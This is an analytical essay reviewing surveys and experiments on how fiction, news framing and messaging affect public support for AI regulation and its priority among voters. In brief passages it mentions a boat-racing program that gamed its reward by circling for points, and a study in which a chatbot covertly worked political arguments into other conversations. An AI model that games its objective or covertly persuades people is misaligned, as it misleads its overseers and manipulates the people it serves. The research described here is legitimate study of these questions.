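A pollster who saw only the bottom row would conclude that science fiction raises support by seven points, even though it lowered support in both groups.

One remedy is to compare people who are similar in other ways. Brewer and colleagues did this by controlling statistically for age, gender, education, income, party, religious attendance, trust in scientific authority and several other factors. Science fiction viewing then had no clear relationship with support for AI, which they measured by averaging answers on developing, funding and banning it. Much of the difference between fans and non-fans may therefore have come from these other factors. However, controls only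 account for traits that researchers measure, and nobody measured how much respondents liked gadgets or imagining the future.

Following the same people over time is a better test because it compares each person with their earlier self. Brewer and colleagues reinterviewed 1,205 of their respondents that autumn, and science fiction viewing did not predict a change in support. Given the margin of error, the change among people who watched almost daily probably differed from the change among people who rarely watched by no more than about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. However, comparing March with September would not detect the effect of a film that frightened someone at the age of twelve.

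The researchers also found that the effect of viewing might depend on how much people followed technology news and talked about technology. Among regular followers of technology news, which was mostly positive at the time, predicted support for AI was 2.89 for keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who ignored technology news, viewers and non-viewers had almost the same predicted support. Fans who often talked about technology were less supportive of AI, with predicted support of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never talked about it.

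Brewer and colleagues suggest that news stories helped fans see the menacing plots as far-fetched, while conversation tended to dwell on the frightening ones. Both ideas are plausible, but adding the three combinations they tested raised the share of variation their model explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%. The figures also describe the extremes of each scale, where probably few people fall.

### Pictures of film villains

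Random assignment keeps people's viewing tastes from biasing the comparison. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) built the experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* into the same March 2020 survey, so its results and the Delaware figures describe the same group of Americans at the same time.

Every participant read a short definition of AI. Some also read a sentence about how AI could make people safer and solve problems, some read one about how it could disrupt lives and end humanity, some read both and some read neither. The researchers separately varied the pictures. One group saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, another saw two real household robots, and a third saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. A fourth saw no pictures. Participants then answered the three questions about developing, funding and banning AI.

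The pictures alone had no clear effect, but the sentences had a small one. Average support was 2.59 out of 4 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a gap of 0.18. Neither average was reliably different from the 2.50 among people who read no sentence. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55.

Pictures and sentences did have an effect in combination. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence and lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the frightening one. This gap of almost half a point is easy to overrate, because it is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of only about 120 people each. Even if neither pictures nor sentences had any effect, that gap would typically be about 0.3 points. Still, picture and sentence matched in both of these groups, which would be unlikely if the gap were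 due to chance alone.

This fits the idea that a film image needs someone to explain what it means for policy. A viewer can't tell from a picture of Ultron whether to oppose research funding, but a sentence about the end of humanity gives more guidance. However, a still picture in a questionnaire can't test narrative transportation, because it has none of the suspense or sympathy that a film builds over two hours.

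### The label "killer robots"

Researchers have tested the fourth step most directly on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Campaigners who want governments to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of exploiting fear of the Terminator.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, examined this accusation in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018). They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion on the weapons, so fictional robots were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" drew more opposition than the technical term.

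Young and Carpenter explain on Good Authority that neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference in the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, however, and only the keenest fans were more opposed when they had answered the film questions first.

The general link between seeing many films and opposing the weapons is a correlation, so the films may not be the cause. The extra opposition after the reminder is better evidence, because the order of the questions was random. It also fits Chong and Druckman's model, since people who have seen hardly any robot films have few memories of them for the question to bring back. But this finding comes from a small subgroup, and such findings often fail to replicate.

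Carpenter had already reported similar results in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), from a national survey the previous year. Neither having seen *Terminator* nor answering film questions first changed support for the weapons. Most opponents who explained themselves gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and accountability for mistakes. The two accounts describe almost the same design and may draw on the same survey, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. In another comparison, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether she called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or a campaign against fully autonomous weapons.

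These fans' answers don't necessarily contradict those of the Delaware fans, who liked AI more than other people did, because the questions were about different things. A fan could want better medical software and still object to a machine that decides whom to shoot, and plenty of science fiction would encourage both opinions.

Other factors can also change opinion on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva (2016), a blog about international relations. He agreed that Americans oppose these weapons in principle, but his experiments showed that support rises when the question presents them as more necessary. Americans in these studies responded to the weapons' purpose and mostly ignored the names researchers used for them.

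### Why campaigners found the films awkward

Films can also affect policy through journalists and campaigners, without changing public opinion. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their main events. Her 2014 article describes how awkward the films were for them.

Scientists began warning about these weapons around 2007, and some later asked established disarmament groups to take up the cause. The groups refused, partly because they feared that people would treat the subject as science fiction, and did not launch a campaign until 2013. If Carpenter is right about their reasons, the films helped delay a campaign for restraint, the opposite of what the common claim predicts.

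Once their campaign had started, campaigners adopted the name "killer robots", which journalists were already using. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, borrowed his reasoning from a character in *Game of Thrones*, "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". The phrase was easy to understand and got them into the news. They reserved it for press releases and otherwise avoided references to the films, choosing a friendly robot called David Wreckham as their mascot. With governments, they talked about "meaningful human control" and the laws of war.

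News editors kept illustrating articles about autonomous weapons with Terminators, sometimes to the dismay of the writers. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, the speakers who mentioned science fiction were supporters of the weapons, who used it to make the campaign against them look hysterical. Campaigners have an interest in appearing sober, so their own account needs some caution, but Carpenter was at the meeting and could check this part herself.

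So the films gave the campaign attention and cost it some credibility. No survey of viewers would detect either effect.

### Experiments with whole stories

A sentence, a picture or a list of titles is a poor substitute for a film. Experiments with complete stories show that fiction can change political opinions, though not always the expected ones. In the three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian fiction, which portrays oppressive or ruined societies, made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, it did not reduce their trust in politics, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

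The nearest equivalent for AI is a small experiment by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned 56 students (average age 21) to watch one of two films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who befriends the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and follows journalists who interview a man claiming to have built a time machine. The students then rated how clearly they understood what care robots could do, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one.

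Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* scored one point higher on understanding, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 higher, well within chance. About two weeks later, the gaps were 0.97 for understanding and 0.12 for willingness. The film had improved their understanding of the technology, and the improvement lasted, but it had not made them noticeably keener on it.

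Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to see them as compatible with their principles, and those who did were more willing to use them. The first link comes from random assignment, but the later ones are correlations between students' answers. Someone who already liked the thought of a robot carer might score highly on all of them. The researchers also suggest that understanding a robot better may put some people off, which would cancel out part of any gain.

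The sample was far too small to settle the matter. With 28 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The gap between Bingaman and colleagues' two sentences was 0.17 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take about 540 people in each group. The students also watched in groups of 5 to 18, where they could influence one another. *Robot and Frank* is an affectionate film, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous human arrogance might have produced a more negative response.

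### Videos and talks about extinction

Non-fiction about AI danger has changed views more than fiction has, though in weaker tests. Alexia Georgiadis tested news articles and videos about extinction risk for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online, in ten groups of 50. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

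There was no control group, and participants gave their second answers in the same session. People who answer the same question just before and just after an alarming video can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see. Some may also have been thinking about the question for the first time, and would have changed their answer when asked again even without a video.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper on a talk and discussion at Harvard University, has a similar design. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restrictions rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

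An audience that begins at 50% is unusual. The two studies worded the question differently, and one reports an average and the other a median, but the gap between 13.5% and 50% is still a good measure of how much people who come to hear about AI danger can differ from paid online survey respondents. People who buy tickets to a documentary about AI danger would differ in the same way.

### How to measure the effect of *The AI Doc*

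No published study seems to have measured how *The AI Doc* has affected its viewers. Organisers have held screenings with discussions, including one on 28 May described in Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), but these discussions don't show whether anyone in the audience changed their mind. In Nader and colleagues' ratings, about 57% of people called *Black Mirror*'s portrayal of AI realistic, the highest figure for any title on the list, but this doesn't show whether watching the series changed their views of real AI.

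Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc*, expects it to repeat the success of *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. In Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?*, he says 150 million people saw the earlier film, and he credits it with the biggest change in public pressure on the industry and with contributing to bans on social media for children. The audience figure doesn't measure the film's effect on viewers' opinions, and parents, journalists and politicians were also warning about social media in those years.

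An experiment could measure how *The AI Doc* affects views of AI. Researchers would recruit adults who had not seen the film, ask whether they would choose to watch it, and then randomly assign each person to one of three groups, whatever their answer. The first group would watch *The AI Doc*, the second would watch a documentary of similar length on another subject, and the third would read a plain summary of the film's claims. Comparing the first two groups would show the film's effect, and comparing the first and third would show how much the storytelling adds to the information. The answers about choice would show whether the film affects people who would choose to watch it differently from those who would not.

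Researchers should measure each step of the common claim by asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is, how worried they are, whether they think AI needs regulation, whether they support a specific rule at a stated cost, and where they rank AI against issues such as inflation. According to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*, the film argues for international coordination, openness from companies and legal accountability, so these would be natural rules to ask about. Asking the same questions again two weeks and three months later would show how much of any effect lasted.

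The numbers needed are large but manageable. To detect a rise from a share p₁ to a share p₂, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of respondents thought government had done too little. Detecting a rise to 70% would require about 1,370 people in each group, almost fifty times as many as in the *Robot and Frank* experiment.

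Many people would not finish the film, and some in the other groups would watch it on their own. Dropping them from the analysis would bring back the problem of taste, since people who give up on a film about AI differ from people who finish it. Researchers should therefore compare everyone by assigned group, then divide the difference in opinion by the difference in viewing rates. If 60% of the first group and 5% of the second watched the film, a two-point gap in support would mean that it shifted support among people who watched because of the study by 2 / 0.55, or about 3.6 points. At those viewing rates, researchers would need about 4,500 people in each group to detect a five-point effect on those viewers.

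Netflix could run a cheaper version by promoting the film on the home screens of randomly chosen subscribers, then surveying both those subscribers and others who did not see the promotion.

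## What one-sided news stories do to support for regulation

A news article is much easier to test than a film. Participants can read one in a minute or two, nearly all of them finish it, and a researcher can write one version that stresses a harm and another that stresses a benefit. Most of these experiments on AI used American readers, and some measured only opinions of AI. For example, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) found that an article stressing progress increased German readers' trust in AI, but this does not show whether those readers wanted fewer rules.

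### Two texts about electricity

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did ask about rules. They randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% alongside efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each pair, one text credited a scientist and the other a news article. The fifth group, the control, read nothing. The table combines the scientist and news versions of each text.

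| Question, on a scale from −100 to 100 | Control group average | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

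Support for regulation was 9.7 points higher after the negative text than after the positive one, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences from the control group are less certain. Support was 5.4 points higher than in the control group after the negative text, with a p-value of 0.027 on a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. That test is legitimate because the researchers registered their prediction in advance, but the more usual two-sided test gives 0.053. Support was 4.2 points lower than in the control group after the positive text, a difference that could be due to chance on either test. The choice of frame therefore clearly mattered, but it is less clear how far each text moved people from where they started.

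Whether 5.4 points is a lot depends on how widely people's answers differ. The published standard errors make it possible to estimate this, because for two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂

standard error = standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The negative text raised support for regulation by about 0.11 standard deviations, and the positive text lowered it by about 0.08. These figures use a standard deviation of about 51, estimated by dividing the negative text's standard error before adjustment for participants' backgrounds (3.02) by √(1/859 + 1/426), for 859 readers and 426 people in the control group.

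An effect of 0.11 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the negative text would favour regulation more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the text had no effect. The average score already favoured stricter rules, and the text raised it from 42 to 47. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, the share of people on the favourable side of zero would have risen only from about 79% to 82%, because a shift this small can change the side of only those near the middle.

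A ceiling effect can't explain why the effects were so small. The control group's average was 58 points from the top of the scale and 142 from the bottom, so the positive text had much more room to lower support than the negative text had to raise it, yet it moved support no further.

A better explanation is that the environment is only one of many things people consider. Each text changed beliefs about AI's effect on the environment about five times as much as it changed support for regulation. This would happen in Chong and Druckman's weighted sum if the environment had a weight of about 0.2, so that a 29-point change in those beliefs changed the total by about 6 points. Considerations the texts did not mention, such as jobs and privacy, would make up the other 0.8. This estimate is rough, because the margin of error on the negative text's effect allows a weight anywhere from zero to nearly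 0.4.

The subsidy result supports the idea that a story shifts opinion most on a policy that closely matches it. The positive text described savings in buildings, and the subsidy would pay for equipment that produces those savings. Support rose by 15.4 points, or about 0.28 standard deviations. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this match as one reason for the rise. Another is probably that few people had firm views on subsidising smart thermostats, since the control group's average was near neutral.

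The source of the information made little difference. Support for regulation rose by 7.6 points when the negative text was attributed to a scientist and by 3.3 when it was attributed to a news article, but with about 430 people in each group, a gap of 4.3 points could easily be chance. The source clearly affected only one outcome in the study, people's preference for smart fridges.

### A broader article and the problem of fast readers

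In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen (2025) gave American adults either a mock news article about the benefits of AI in general, one about its risks, or only a definition of AI. The risk article raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21 on a seven-point scale, and the benefit article did not lower it. Both articles changed beliefs about AI more than they changed views on regulation.

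A rise of 0.21 is about what would result if one reader in five moved up one step and the rest didn't move. It is also close to the gap between the American and Chinese averages in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, though that survey asked a different question. The 5.4-point rise among readers of the electricity text equals 0.16 on a seven-point scale, where the standard deviation is about 1.5. If answers to Palm and colleagues' question varied as much, their risk article had an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. The two studies used different texts and questions but found fairly similar increases in support after a negative story.

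The two results on positive stories seem to conflict, since support fell after the positive electricity text but not after the article on AI's benefits. One likely reason is that the electricity text was more directly relevant to the rule in question. If AI cuts emissions, there is less need for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. But someone who learns that AI can detect cancer has no particular reason to think that federal regulation matters less, and might even want it more, to keep patients safe. The two results may also be compatible. The fall of 4.2 points is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and the experiment that found no fall could have missed a small one.

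Palm and colleagues removed people who read too fast, but only from the groups that read an article. This can create a difference between groups even if the articles have no effect. Suppose one participant in five rushes through the survey, and these people rate regulation at 5.0 on average, compared with 5.4 for everyone else. The article groups, without their fast readers, would average 5.4, while the definition group, which still includes its own, would average 5.32. Both articles would seem to have raised support by 0.08.

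With these invented numbers, the real effect of the risk article would be 0.13 rather than 0.21, and the benefit article would have lowered support by 0.08 unnoticed. If the people who rushed favored regulation more than the rest, the risk article's effect would instead be larger than it looked.

Brodeur and colleagues dropped the fastest 5% of every group, including the control group, which avoids most of this problem. Another rule they had planned would have caused a similar one. It excluded anyone who could not say at the end that the survey was about AI and the environment, but people in the control group had read nothing about the environment and were more likely to answer that it was about AI and employment. The researchers relaxed the rule, which kept 111 people in the sample. They also published the results under the original rule, where the negative text's effect was 5.2 points and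 the positive text's was −5.0, so the change made little difference.

Palm and colleagues' risk article also covered many harms at once, so nobody can tell which of them made readers think regulation more important.

### Fear and hope

A story about danger can also vary in tone. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (short for existential risk), by Johanna Roniger, describes an experiment from her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or it gets out of control. The fear version dealt only with the dangers, the hope version described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

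The fear article raised perceived risk the most. In the control group, 2% of people rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. Roniger also asked whether people would support a federal agency for AI like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Readers of each article were more supportive than the control group. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant.

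The experiment shows that an article about catastrophic risk can raise support for a regulator, whether its tone is hopeful or fearful. It doesn't show that hope works better than fear. With about 300 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, which is twice the effect of the negative electricity text.

Roniger's explanation for the strength of the hope article is that its readers thought regulation more likely to work and found the article more credible. This makes sense, because a reader who believes in a danger but thinks no law could reduce it has little reason to want the law. People who felt more fear also supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. However, she measured these feelings and judgements after people had read the articles rather than assigning them at random, and people who already like regulation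 probably also tend to think that it works.

Unlike Palm and colleagues' article on benefits, the hope article described AI as potentially catastrophic, and its optimism was about reducing that danger. This may be why it raised support for regulation when the benefit article did not.

Tone seems to have mattered more for a stronger policy. When Roniger asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, the fear article had the largest effect, and people who felt more hope were less likely to support a pause. Hopeful readers may think a regulator would be enough.

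Roniger acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that she wrote the articles herself, so they differ in more than emotion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reduced the second problem by using ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style.

### Messages that explain how AI works

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues, tested 32 short messages in three online experiments with 7,867 US adults in total (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Participants either read one message, which they had to keep on screen for at least 30 seconds, or read nothing. The messages included definitions of AI, metaphors, appeals to justice or rights, and criticism of big corporations.

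Some messages changed beliefs. People who read that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people scored 6.5% higher than the control group on questions about whether biased AI causes harm. A version that mentioned society's biases but not power raised scores by only 1.75%, which could be due to chance. Describing AI as an amplifier of bias made people about 4% less inclined to think that AI is unbiased. Explaining how many people it takes to build and run an AI system weakened the belief that AI doesn't need humans.

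The surveys also asked about policy in more detail than most surveys do. After a warning that some measures might raise taxes, participants rated proposals such as letting citizens sue AI companies and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. They also said whether reducing AI's harms should be an urgent priority for government. But the Institute's published charts cover only beliefs about bias and how AI works. One possible reason is that the messages had no measurable effect on support for policy, since an organisation that advises campaigners would presumably want to publicise such an effect.

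Even so, missing results are weak evidence that the messages failed, because each group had only about 225 people and detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would take about 1,400 per group. The FrameWorks Institute reports that some people suggested more government regulation after hearing the amplifier metaphor in one-to-one interviews. But people who have just heard about a harm and are then asked about solutions are quite likely to mention regulation anyway.

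Some of the results may also be due to chance. The surveys covered five broad subjects, so 32 messages allow up to 160 comparisons with the control groups. Even if no message had any effect, about eight of 160 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test. The Institute also gives some weight to results that pass only a 10% test.

The experiments are old, too. According to the methods supplement, they ran between July 2022 and March 2023, which includes the release of ChatGPT, but researchers refined the survey messages using focus groups from August 2023. At least one of these dates must be wrong. Either way, most participants had much less experience of AI than people do now.

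The Institute recommends defining AI as a computer program that finds patterns in data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and focus groups, people who had worried about AI taking over seemed reassured by this definition and talked more about how humans could control AI. The Institute considers that a success because it wants people to pay attention to harms to poorer and minority communities.

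Someone who takes extinction risk seriously would object that the risk has little to do with consciousness. The boat-racing program that circled a lagoon collecting points pursued the wrong goal without being conscious. A calming message might also reduce support for regulation, because Roniger found that people who felt more fear were more supportive of it. But the Institute argues that people who can see the human decisions behind AI will find it easier to imagine changing them. To find out which effect is larger, an experiment would have to measure support for regulation after people are given the reassuring definition.

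### When readers hear both sides

Outside experiments, people who read an alarming story about AI often come across an optimistic one too. Political scientists call this competitive framing. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported that people who heard two opposing frames mostly chose the side that fitted their existing values. Chong and Druckman later found that an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it, and that opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out.

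Few studies have tested this for AI. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read both a hopeful and a frightening sentence were about as supportive of AI as people who read neither. In *Artists or art thieves*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) showed one group of Americans tweets with competing views of AI image generators, but the study measured opinions of the generators.

Nobody in the electricity experiment read both texts. If the two effects added up, reading both would have raised support for regulation by about 1.2 points, or 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for an ordinary survey to detect. The media could therefore appear to have no influence on a public that regularly hears both stories, even though each story was having an effect.

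However, hearing two sides doesn't always return people to their original views. The Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* combined a talk with a two-sided conversation, and the audience still left with much higher estimates of the risk. They also became more confident in their estimates, and people whose estimates rose most tended to gain the most confidence. The researchers take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But the study had no control group, and the more worried side may have made the better case that evening.

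In political debate, people also choose between policies, and the description of the alternative can affect their views more than any article. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked about banning a local data centre. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative had mandatory safeguards. A reporter who leaves out the safeguards, or a developer who promises them and never delivers, could have a large influence on local opinion. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI varied from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. That 19-point range is several times the effect of the electricity texts, though a majority supported oversight in every version.

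### After a few weeks

Palm and colleagues measured opinion straight after people had read the article, and Brodeur and colleagues leave how long their effects last to future research. No published experiment seems to have asked readers about AI regulation again weeks later. The nearest test for AI is the small study in which students who watched *Robot and Frank* still understood care robots better after two weeks.

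Recent experiments with chatbots that try to change people's political opinions give some idea of how fast such effects fade:

- In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their views remained.
- In an experiment described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that defended social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, or 60% of the original.
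- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted people again in September 2026. The AI had kept about 14% of its effect, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The shares of the effect that remained, 60% after three weeks and about 40% after a month, both fit an effect that halves every three or four weeks. If the effect of the negative electricity text faded at the same rate, it would have shrunk from 5.4 points to about 2.2 after a month. A study would need about 8,600 people in each group to detect an effect that small, more than the FrameWorks Institute surveyed in all three of its experiments combined.

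The effects of news articles may well fade at a different rate from those of conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same AI models, and people may also remember a conversation for longer. The British topics weren't about AI either. Many people have thought less about AI regulation than about taxes or immigration, so a story might change their views more easily, and a later story might change them again.

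Chong and Druckman found in 2010 that when opposing messages arrived weeks apart, many people gave more weight to the later one because the earlier one had faded. Someone who read about AI's risks in March and its medical benefits in April would lean towards the benefits in a poll at the end of April. People who formed a firm opinion when they read the first story were less likely to favour the later one. So the news in the last few weeks before a vote may matter more than a larger number of stories the year before.

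News coverage also repeats itself, which could make up for the fading. But the main experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gives some reason to doubt that repetition adds much when people aren't paying attention to the argument. In a survey, one open conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. Views changed very little over eight weeks in which a chatbot covertly worked arguments about basic income into other conversations.

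The difference probably comes partly from attention, since people in a survey have agreed to discuss the subject. Similarly, researchers paid participants in the experiments on AI articles to read a text and questioned them straight afterwards. Someone who skims the same article on a phone will probably take in much less of it.

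## Which harms make people want action on AI

The articles in these experiments mostly changed support for regulation only slightly, and most readers already supported it. The priority people give AI has more room to rise. In one survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In another, from October 2026, only 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

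### AI's place among other problems

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments for action on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that respondents ranked AI low among public problems, behind unemployment, mental health, climate change and war. Yet 60% were concerned about what AI would do to relationships, and 57% about what it would do to jobs.

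More Americans came to see AI as a priority for the federal government during 2026. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. According to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7% picked AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest increase for any issue that year. By then AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

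Priority tripled over the same ten months from a much lower starting point, while the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% to 66%.

AI's rank also depends on how many issues people can choose. In May 2026, *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (Navigator Research, 2026) let 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts choose one. A few weeks later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) let 3,008 registered voters choose two. The AP-NORC survey let people name several.

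| US poll, 2026 | Answers allowed | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | One | 1% |
| Jain, May–June | Two | 6% |
| Navigator Research, August | Five | 11% |
| Navigator Research, October | Five | 21% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes, October | Several | 35% |

Few people rank AI first, but a growing number rank it fourth or fifth. The rows differ in date, sample and number of answers, so only Navigator's repeated question shows a trend.

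When voters must choose one issue, most choose something other than AI. On election day in November, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

Congressional staff also doubted that AI would be a top issue for voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included the cost of living. If a member of Congress has staff who think this, the member has little electoral reason to spend time on an AI bill, even one that most voters would support.

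Some polls rank AI higher. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI mattered more to American voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. A British firm, Public First, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, GZERO Media (2026) reports. Asking about the next five years probably raises AI's ranking, since people can expect it to cause trouble later without wanting Congress to deal with it before petrol prices.

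These rankings may also miss some concern about AI. A clerk who fears that software will take her job may tell a pollster that her main issue is jobs and the economy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure, not as a separate problem. This fits Navigator's October survey, in which 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the country's economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of people who were confident about either.

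### Eighteen messages on six themes

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The study used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages picked at random from the 18 and chose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3.3 times per participant on average and about 3,540 times across the whole sample.

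A simple way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

If people chose a message as the most compelling 1,240 times and as the least compelling 530 times, its score would be 710 / 3,540, or about +0.20. If everyone chose at random, every message would score close to zero.

MaxDiff makes participants choose between messages, so it can rank them even for someone who finds AI alarming and might rate all 18 five out of five. But the scores are only relative. Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score below zero even if participants found all of them persuasive. A theme's score also depends on the other messages in the test. If the researchers had replaced the jobs messages with less persuasive ones, the other themes would have scored higher.

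Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording mattered least. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and the researchers note that the test ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

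Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, mental health averaged about zero. Better-written messages might have improved the result for existential risk, although its poor result across so many groups makes this less likely.

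People may not connect jobs with politics, even though jobs scored highest in the test. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about work but tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Jobs may therefore prompt fewer letters to Congress than the second-place theme, because few parents would think that a child should deal with a manipulative chatbot alone.

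### Three explanations for the failure of extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people respond badly to messages about extinction:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive. They hold on to their existing view of the world and dismiss the message.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People asked to project something that doubles every year usually guess far too low. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Someone who underestimates this will find it hard to believe that AI could go from a useful chatbot to a danger to humanity within a few years.
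- **Lack of personal connection.** People remember and respond to information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Most people know someone who has lost a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

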